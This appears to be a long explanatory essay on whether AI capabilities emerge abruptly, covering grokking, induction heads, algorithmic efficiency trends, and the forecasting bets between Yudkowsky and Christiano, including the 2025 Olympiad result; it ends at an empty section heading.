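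Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a way both sides could be partly right. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Most researchers train only one model or a few at each size, but they repeated the training from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models had learned to handle longer numbers. As the models grew, the chance of success rose gradually, but the most common result jumped.

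Luria and Delbrück learned more from the variation between bacterial cultures than from the average, and the variation between training runs is similarly informative. Suppose a training run's chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the jump could come at any of the four steps between sizes. Another researcher using the same method and data could easily report a different critical size.

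The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They then took a real language model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its last layers in 80 different ways, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent every run scored at least roughly as well as guessing. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

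Some abruptness remained even in the distribution. Transformers with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, and successful runs first appeared quite suddenly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a graph of single runs would have put the threshold too high. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the largest models, because training hundreds of them would cost too much.

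### A circuit that formed before the score moved

In the cases so far, a jump in the observed trend made people suspect a jump in the process behind it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, where the mechanism changed while the visible score stayed flat.

Researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those sums right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. A 2022 paper had first reported this kind of delayed success and called it grokking.

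Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network uses. It turns each number into an angle, as if placing it on a clock face, and adds the angles. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c a score that is roughly the sum, over five frequencies k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer makes the angle zero, or a whole number of turns, so it scores 1 at every frequency. One frequency alone would be unreliable, because at k = 14 an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network also uses the frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

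To check this account, the researchers deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent.

Knowing the method, the researchers used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the method.

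| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | What the two measures show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | The network isn't using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling as the network sheds its memorized answers |

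For about 8,000 epochs, a circuit that could solve the whole problem was forming while the loss on both the training sums and the unseen ones stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers were still adding noise, which drowned out the circuit's output on unseen sums. Performance on those sums jumped when weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, removed the memorized answers.

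This is a real example of the hidden component described earlier, which adds nothing to the total until it passes a threshold. At epoch 8,000, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether a network was close to generalizing or never would, though it would have been easy to tell with the right internal measure.

Nanda and colleagues found their measures by taking apart the finished network, so at epoch 8,000 nobody would have known which five frequencies to look for. They also measured the sum of the squared parameters, which requires no such knowledge, and it fell throughout circuit formation. An observer could have seen from this that something was changing, but not that the change would be useful. None of the measures could predict when the jump would come.

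The measures don't transfer well between tasks, either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good indicator for modular addition depends on how few frequencies dominate, while one for modular multiplication depends on the balance between sines and cosines. If the right indicator changes between two tasks this similar, we shouldn't expect to have one ready for an ability that no system has yet.

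Grokking also depends on training conditions. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or something like it, and with enough data their scores on training and unseen sums improved together. Grokking occurs outside toy arithmetic too. Berti and colleagues report that in 2025 Abramov and others produced it on questions that require combining several real-world facts, after adding extra facts to the training data.

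### The bump in the loss curve

Many of the abilities that seem to emerge in language models depend on in-context learning, the use of material earlier in the prompt, such as worked examples. When Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks in 2023, they found almost no emergent abilities without examples in the prompt. (Today's models are far more capable, so the result may not apply to them.)

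Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of in-context learning to one mechanism, the induction head. This component finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If the first page of a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. It also makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as the researchers saw when they tried the opening of a Harry Potter book.

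"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15, so the model typically gave the right token at most about 1.16 times as much probability at the later position. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, which raised that ratio to about 1.5, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. In a large model, this happens in perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

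Olsson and colleagues altered their models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, since the two forming at the same time doesn't prove it. Transformers with only one layer can't normally build induction heads, and they never developed much in-context learning. They did develop it after a small design change made induction heads possible. In small models with several layers, removing the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning, and nearly all of it in the simplest models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later confirmed the link in a controlled experiment on a simpler task. The network first learned to pick at random between the two labels in its prompt, and then its loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed.

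The bump was visible only because the change affected a great many tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely change the overall loss. If one token in 10,000 is part of a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. A smooth overall loss curve is therefore compatible with many abrupt changes in rarer skills.

The flat stretch after the bump is ambiguous too. As training goes on, the model gets better at predicting the 50th token, so a further improvement of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues think additional mechanisms may be contributing by then, even though the score stays constant.

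### From small networks to large ones

The evidence about induction heads gets weaker as the models get bigger. For the smallest models, Olsson and colleagues could show cause and effect. For large ones, they had mostly correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of training, and no experiments in which they removed the heads. Something else, such as a general ability to combine the work of different layers, might have formed in the same period and caused both changes.

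Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to reverse engineer even a one-layer network that performed a single task. A large model contains many more circuits, for much harder tasks. Researchers have since found internal mechanisms for a handful of abilities in language models, including a circuit for abstract symbolic reasoning that Yang and others described in 2025. But according to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested in this way. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that benchmark curves alone, whether smooth or abrupt, can't establish emergence, and that researchers should first have to identify an internal mechanism.

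Experiments on small networks show that a useful mechanism can grow for a long time without affecting a score. They don't show how often this happens in large systems. Plenty of data prevents grokking in the small networks, so hidden growth might be rare for skills that are common in the training text and more likely for unusual ones, though this is a guess.

Even a complete understanding of today's language models would address only part of the separate-process hypothesis. The circuits in these experiments formed inside the network the researchers were testing. If the decisive capability comes from a different kind of system, as Byrnes expects, examining a language model's parameters will not reveal it.

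### Many inventions behind one falling line

Hidden change also occurs outside the network, in the methods people use to train it. A trend in training efficiency can look like the result of one process when it is the combined effect of many inventions.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making it 31 times faster, although the average record reduced the time by only about 4 per cent.

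The first 15-fold reduction came from 21 innovations in almost every part of the model and its training, from the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) to a new version of the programming library. This resembles the progress Christiano expects in a crowded field. People found large improvements early and smaller ones later, and no single idea accounts for most of the total.

The progress wasn't very steady, though. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to about 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months. The record time halved almost four times in the first eight months and about once in the next fourteen. Someone who knew only the first and last records would have inferred a halving every 4.4 months, which is too slow for the first period and too fast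 for the second.

Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. That is a 600-fold reduction, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests, only as a plausible split, that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. Any four factors that multiply to 600 would match the total equally well, just as any two growth rates with the same sum produce the same exponential.

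Ablation experiments can separate some of the factors. Researchers remove one improvement from a modern training method, or replace it with the older technique, and measure how much more computation the model needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year. Another researcher had argued that the total might be about ten times too high, but even then efficiency would have doubled each year.

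Most individual improvements were small. According to Byrnes's account of the results, a mixture of experts (in which only part of the network handles each token) roughly doubled efficiency, and five other well-known changes together improved it by a factor of less than 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements can overlap, so their combined gain can be smaller than the product of their separate gains.

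Much of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and the other was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 to the balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. To see why scale matters, suppose the advantage of a new method over the old one grows with the computation C used in training:

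advantage = constant × C^γ

If developers multiply C by 4 every year and γ is 0.25, the advantage grows by a factor of 4^0.25, or about 1.41, each year. Even if nobody has invented anything since the switch, algorithms appear to improve by 41 per cent a year when measured against the old method, but not at all when measured against the new one. This is why, as Gundlach and colleagues report, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm.

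In this example, a single invention produces a steady trend that would stop if developers stopped using more computation. The efficiency curve alone can't distinguish one such invention from a steady stream of new ideas. Training the old and new methods at several sizes can separate these cases, because a scale-dependent advantage grows with size even when the algorithms stay fixed.

The speedrun can't detect such effects, since every entry trains a model of about the same small size. Gundlach makes this criticism himself in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, and adds that some records exploit quirks of the contest. METR warns that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may look very different from what matters above 100 billion. This omission matters for the separate-process hypothesis because a method that is barely better than its rival in a small experiment could be far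 better in a large one. Small experiments may therefore reveal that a new approach exists while badly understating its importance. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's camps later argued about whether the transformer itself counted as a jump.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the limits of a new approach, which would make takeoff fast, with a future paradigm going from its first success to its full power in a short time. But he describes himself as far from an expert, the experiments he relies on cover progress only up to 2023, and he leaves out the methods that let models handle long texts because he doesn't know how to measure their effect. The speedrun gives his argument mixed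 support. Contributors found a 15-fold gain within eight months, but they were still finding improvements more than a year later.

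## Predictions that Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to test

People who disagree about the future of AI can write down what they expect and wait, though they can't rerun its history hundreds of times, as Zhao and colleagues reran the training of their small transformers. In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several days on the chat service Discord, with Ajeya Cotra often acting as interpreter, looking for events that would distinguish their models before the decisive capability arrived. They found a handful of rough indicators, and two months later they found one thing to bet on.

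### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky and Christiano first considered AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind that had surprised people in 2016 by beating one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky saw the win as a sign that AI doesn't advance on a predictable schedule, and Christiano tried to work out how much earlier than expected the win had come.

Elo ratings measure strength from the results of games, and a player with a lead of 200 points should win about three games in four. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano puts AlphaGo's successor about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, five years earlier:

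3,200/200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

He lowered his estimate to account for extra hardware and for the inflated ratings that systems tend to get when they play against themselves, and settled on roughly ten years. That is about AI Impacts' threshold for counting a jump as a discontinuity.

Christiano had first done the calculation in "stones", the unit of handicap in Go. Yudkowsky wondered whether somebody had picked that measure in hindsight because it made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014.

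Yudkowsky and Christiano roughly agreed on the size of AlphaGo's jump but drew different lessons from it. Christiano pointed out that very few people had worked on Go, so a large, well-funded team could leap ahead, as his view allows. Yudkowsky did not recall anyone in the field saying a year beforehand that the best human players were about to lose, and said he would be impressed if Christiano had predicted it. Advance prediction seems the right standard for both of them, since almost any view can be made to fit AlphaGo afterwards.

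### Why they struggled to find a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought their own model described the ordinary world. Yudkowsky imagined that if they tried to bet on trends, he would point out that the time AI takes to get from human level to far above it has been shrinking, and Christiano would happily bet on the same trend. Both would extrapolate the graph to about the same number.

Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano might disagree more if neither could see the graph and they knew only, say, the values for 2010 and 2011. This would have been a good test, because it would have separated what each man's model implied from what he had looked up. Unfortunately, they both knew the field too well to try it.

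The other obstacle was that Yudkowsky's model is compatible with much of what Christiano's predicts. Suppose Christiano gives some event a 60 per cent chance of happening before the decisive capability arrives, and Yudkowsky gives it 20 per cent. If it happens, the odds shift towards Christiano's model by a factor of three, even though Yudkowsky never ruled the event out. But Christiano didn't have to say when most of these events would happen, so their absence in any given year was almost no evidence against his model. Yudkowsky complained that he had found ways for Christiano to win but none for himself.

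Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to name events that his model allowed but that would make him worry he was wrong. He had earlier asked what shouldn't happen before world output had doubled over four years. Yudkowsky remembered Christiano answering, roughly, "nothing that would double it in one year". That is true on Christiano's view almost by definition, so it gave them nothing to check early.

Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would break upward within two or three years. To see why this was a good idea, suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and each has a 20 per cent chance of breaking upward on Yudkowsky's view and a 5 per cent chance on Christiano's. Four or more breaks would have a 59 per cent chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 1.6 per cent chance on Christiano's, a likelihood ratio of 37. Fewer than four would favour Christiano by 2.4 to 1. Real benchmarks would give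 weaker evidence, because one new model can raise many of them at once. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities each of them would give, and they never drew up the list.

The table shows the main indicators that they did discuss, with their status in October 2026.

| Event | Whose view it would favour | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clever innovation worth more than four times the compute | Yudkowsky | No agreed measurement |
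| $50 billion invested in one model | Christiano, mildly | No public evidence of it |
| $10 trillion spent on training one model | Christiano, strongly | Has not happened |
| Machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 7 per cent world growth | Yudkowsky, but only slightly | Neither has happened |
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Happened in July 2025 |

### Innovations worth more than four times the compute

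Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation, one that took little work compared with all the earlier work on the problem, helped more than quadrupling training compute. He expected the size of a surprising jump to keep shrinking as fields grew. He guessed that the advantage a new idea could give over rivals of the same date was already below tenfold in machine translation, and he expected it to be below twofold for tasks that could transform the economy.

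Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have broken this rule when it appeared in 2017. Christiano thought probably not. Three days earlier he had estimated that LSTMs, the older kind of network, were only about threefold behind transformers at modelling language if people kept tuning them. Then he checked the translation figures in the original transformer paper and, as Christiano and colleagues record, read them as a gain of about 100-fold from English to German and about 10-fold from English to French.

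Christiano accepted the figure as evidence against his view and said that it surprised him, but he stuck to his prediction that wins that big wouldn't keep coming. Although the figure helped Yudkowsky's side, Yudkowsky advised having someone check it, because surprising claims in papers are often wrong.

The threefold and 100-fold figures don't necessarily contradict each other. By 2021 LSTMs had benefited from several more years of tuning, and translation is a different task. But anyone applying a fourfold threshold has to choose the task, rival and year in advance. The gains can also be expressed as discontinuities. If leading developers were quadrupling their compute each year, a 100-fold gain would equal 3.3 years of that growth and a 10-fold gain 1.7 years. If their compute only doubled each year, both gains would equal twice as many years.

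The transformer is also a hand-picked example. Suppose one idea in 1,000 gives a tenfold gain on Christiano's view, and one in 200 on Yudkowsky's. Among 1,000 serious ideas, the chance of finding at least one such gain is then 63 per cent on Christiano's view and 99 per cent on Yudkowsky's, so a single famous case favours Yudkowsky by only 1.6 to 1. Counting all the cases would be much more informative, since we would expect about one on Christiano's view and about five on Yudkowsky's. Christiano made a similar point when he said there were many data points and some definitely went against him.

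They also saw that data for the best test would be hard to get. If a new method matches an old result with a tenth of the compute, the two are easy to compare. More often, a new method produces something that the old one might not reach even with ten times the compute, and nobody will spend ten times the cost of a large model to find out. Yudkowsky doubted that developers would ever release such data for expensive models.

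Five years later, there is still no agreed verdict. The ablation studies found that most individual changes were worth about a twofold increase in training compute or less, as Christiano would expect. The "Chinchilla" correction, which came the year after his prediction, is probably the best candidate for an exception, but its measured value depends on scale. Models that reason in steps before answering are another candidate, but they use extra computation on every answer, so no single multiple of training compute describes their gain.

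The rule might miss a separate process that improves gradually, and this gap matters more than any of these cases. Yudkowsky asked about an idea that is only slightly better when first demonstrated but becomes four or ten times as efficient over the next couple of years, with help from other inventions. He suspected that Christiano would count this as ordinary progress. If so, such a process could overtake the old one without producing the jump that was supposed to reveal it.

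### Money invested in one model

Yudkowsky said he would take it as slight evidence for Christiano's view if investment in a single model started to pass $50 billion. His own view allowed for this, since he could imagine a company simply deciding to spend that much years before the end, but Christiano's view predicted it more narrowly. He would count spending $10 trillion to train a model as much stronger evidence, along with ordinary salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good programmers.

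The $10 trillion marker was of little use as a warning, because Christiano said in the comments on a later post that he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on training one model until after the world had dealt with the risk from misaligned AI. He suggested that smaller sums, such as $1 billion, might be better to bet on, because he probably still thought spending at that level was much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

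Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, but the published totals don't show what one model costs. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. This pays for data centres that train many models, run the finished ones and serve other customers. Suppose a company spends $150 billion on data centres that last five years, and uses a fifth of them for four months to train one model. The model's share of the cost is

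$150 billion × 1/5 × 4/60 = $2 billion

These figures are invented, and they leave out salaries, data, electricity and failed experiments. Still, they show how a company could spend three times Yudkowsky's lower marker in a year without investing close to $50 billion in a model.

The total is more relevant to another of Christiano's indicators. He said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI systems could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving them was still small. Investment is no longer small, so this evidence is now very unlikely to appear. This mildly supports Christiano's expectation that large investment would come before the decisive capability, though Yudkowsky's model also allows for that.

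### A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1859. Yudkowsky thought a machine might prove it while AI still had little effect on the economy. He didn't think Christiano's model ruled this out, but he hoped Christiano would agree that it sounded more like Yudkowsky's model.

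Christiano gave a 1/3 chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 per cent a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90 per cent, which would have made this an excellent test. It wasn't, because Yudkowsky was mostly confident that the world would end before such growth came. Yudkowsky gave the proof itself about a 65 per cent chance of coming before the end of the world if there was a lot of time left, and 40 per cent if there were only about five years.

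On those numbers, a proof would favour Yudkowsky by between 1.2 and 2 to 1, assuming he gave almost no chance to the growth coming first. When the discussion resumed on 24 September, Christiano weakened the test further. He said a proof wouldn't be that surprising, because he would put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the range of useful things AI could do, and 7 per cent growth relatively close to the end.

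World growth is still nowhere near 7 per cent, and the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved, but AI has made a lot of progress in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, including a result about regions where the zeta function has no zeros, which would not prove the full hypothesis even if correct. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims until someone verifies them.

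### Scores that lose touch with what they measured

Yudkowsky worried about the indicator he had chosen, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Developers might be able to target the problem with existing methods that were still far from AGI, in which case a proof would be weaker evidence about AGI than it seemed.

He said that when people target a metric, its trend will usually continue while the metric stops tracking whatever made it interesting. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the invented example below, developers train their models on questions that resemble a public test more closely each year.

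| Year | Score on the public test | Score on new questions of the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 3 | 60 | 53 |
| 4 | 70 | 55 |

The public score rises by ten points every year, but progress on new questions has almost stopped. The score now measures how well developers prepare for the test, so a person who follows only that score sees a perfectly steady trend and misses the slowdown.

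If Yudkowsky is right, a benchmark is about equally likely to stay on trend whether or not the underlying ability is still growing, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the same argument could be used to dismiss any smooth benchmark, in which case no amount of smooth data can count against him. To avoid this, someone has to say beforehand how to tell when a benchmark has stopped tracking the ability, for instance by using new questions that developers have never seen.

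Yudkowsky suggested that people's sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also harder to measure and bet on. Cotra proposed betting on how coherent language models seemed. She thought he was implying that people might not find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3. Few people who have used both would now say GPT-4 is no more coherent, but he never agreed to the bet, so the outcome can't count against him.

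People can also misread what an accurate trend implies. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach this speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about the graph of computing power but wrong about nearly everything he derived from it, because the graph omitted progress in algorithms. Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't agree on whether the extrapolation had failed. Yudkowsky had taken the book to imply human-level AI around 2010. Christiano read it as a forecast for about 2030, and suggested that this date should still look reasonable from Yudkowsky's own perspective.

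### The Olympiad bet

The one prediction that produced a clear result was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their probabilities in November 2021, and Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set them out:

- Christiano gave 8 per cent to an AI, built before the contest, winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025.
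- Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.
- Christiano gave 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. His comments are in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market page about the bet. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and only complete solutions counted. It could write ordinary or formal proofs, and it could produce many attempts and choose among them. Its makers couldn't run a hundred separate attempts and report the best, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

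Google DeepMind's systems came close in 2024, when they solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. But Willison notes that they took up to three days on some, and that people first had to translate the problems into formal language.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that some people doubted the claim because OpenAI hadn't cooperated with the Olympiad on testing. Google DeepMind's announcement a few days later made that objection much less important for the bet. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano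 confirmed it.

The likelihood ratio is

16% / 8% = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky

Someone who had trusted the two men equally as forecasters, and had no other evidence, should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought that outcome likely.

A single bet of this kind can't establish much. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had made many independent bets, with Christiano always giving 8 per cent and Yudkowsky 16, and Yudkowsky's numbers were correct. The successes would favour Yudkowsky, but most bets would fail, and each failure would slightly favour Christiano. On average, it would take about 80 bets to reach odds of 16 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

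Even the factor of two depends on details that have little to do with AI. Christiano's first figure, for the end of 2025, was below 4 per cent. He raised it within days, after looking at old problems and noticing how often a contestant could win gold with only four correct answers. If he had kept to 4 per cent, the ratio would have been 4. He and Yudkowsky also hadn't settled whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. Christiano thought he would have given 10 per cent if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until December, which would have made the ratio 1.6. Yudkowsky had just heard that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 per cent, and he got his own rough figure by doubling it.

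### A better forecaster or a better model of AI?

Neither man stated how probable a gold medal would be under rival accounts of the hidden mechanism, but Christiano came close. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That would move the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so his implied likelihood ratio was 7/3, or about 2.3. Since his overall probability of a gold medal was 8 per cent, these figures imply a probability of about 13 per cent if takeoff would be hard and 6 per cent if it wouldn't.

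His reason was that an early win would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling. In the same post, though, he said the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proof, or about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. These reservations seem more convincing than the planned change from 30 to 50. He had also said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

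The result is better evidence about the speed of AI progress, because an Olympiad gold by 2025 is more likely if progress is fast, whether it comes from one process or two. Christiano had planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent if this happened, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. He wrote in 2025 that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

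How the systems won gold may reveal more about the mechanism than when they won it. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was most likely to win, in a lucky year with several mechanical problems, but language models won instead. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that its model used only general-purpose techniques and wasn't built for the Olympiad. Google had prepared its model more directly for the Olympiad by giving it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach such problems.

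The win also followed visible progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that models already on sale did fairly well on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given four tries and solved one problem of medium difficulty, with substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Before the contest, traders put the chance of gold at 45 per cent, far above either man's forecast from 2021. The capability seems to have come sooner than Christiano expected, but from the kind of system people were already measuring. That fits the single-process hypothesis slightly better, although Yudkowsky never claimed that an Olympiad medal would need a separate process.

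The 2025 result fit Christiano's other prediction. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth, a combinatorics puzzle that also stumped 569 of the 630 contestants. DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 the year before, but Christiano had said to treat problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems hadn't solved problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no rival figure for this prediction, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate.

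## AI revenue as evidence about takeoff

The Olympiad bet took almost four years to produce one result, whereas AI companies report revenue several times a year. In 2023 Christiano argued that these reports were already evidence for slow takeoff.

Most people in the dispute expect explosive growth eventually, with AI doubling world output every year, so useful evidence has to come from before then. World output is a poor early guide because, on either view, AI has a large effect on it only fairly close to that point. Christiano therefore looked at revenue from AI systems.

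### Using up the range

On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins, so the automation of the whole economy looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. On the fast view, they earn less. Its defenders hadn't said how much less, so Christiano guessed a range, from $10 million a year, roughly what a team of ten might bring in, to $10 trillion, just below the slow view's figure. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so explosive growth was as likely to begin at revenues between $10 million and $100 million as between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

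If yearly revenue reaches R dollars without explosive growth, then

share of the range used up = (log₁₀ R − 7) / 6

The slow view implied that revenue would certainly get that far. The fast view gave this a probability equal to the unused share of the range. The likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / (1 − share used up) = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

| Yearly AI revenue | Share of the range used up | Likelihood ratio for slow takeoff |
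| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 0 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that large, general AI models would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and thought they would probably reach $10 billion within two or three years. That forecast held up. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), bringing the two companies' combined revenue to roughly $18 billion.

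### Alice and Bob

On this test, rising revenue can only favour slow takeoff. Christiano accepted this and explained it with two imaginary forecasters. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. Before time 1, Alice's probability that the world still exists at time t is 1, and Bob's is 1 − t. If it does still exist, the evidence favours Alice by a ratio of 1/(1 − t). This ratio is 2 at the halfway point and 10 at time 0.9, and it rises slightly with each moment the world survives, even if Bob is right.

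This may look rigged, but it isn't. Suppose an observer starts at even odds between Alice and Bob. There is a 25 per cent chance that the world ends before the halfway point, which would prove Bob right, and a 75 per cent chance that it doesn't, which would lower his probability to one third. The average of the two outcomes is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

so the observer has no reason to expect the evidence to go against Bob overall. The trouble is that all the evidence for Bob arrives at once, when it is too late to use. Evidence for a fast takeoff would likewise consist mainly of the takeoff.

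One commenter pointed out that the same evidence also helps people who think AGI is impossible. In the example, they correspond to a third forecaster, Carol, who thinks the world will never end. Carol and Alice both gave survival to time t a probability of 1, so nothing observed before time 1 can favor one of them over the other. Similarly, we'd expect AI revenue of $100 billion a year whether it is on its way to tens of trillions or AI will remain a large but ordinary industry.

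### The calculation with 2026 revenue

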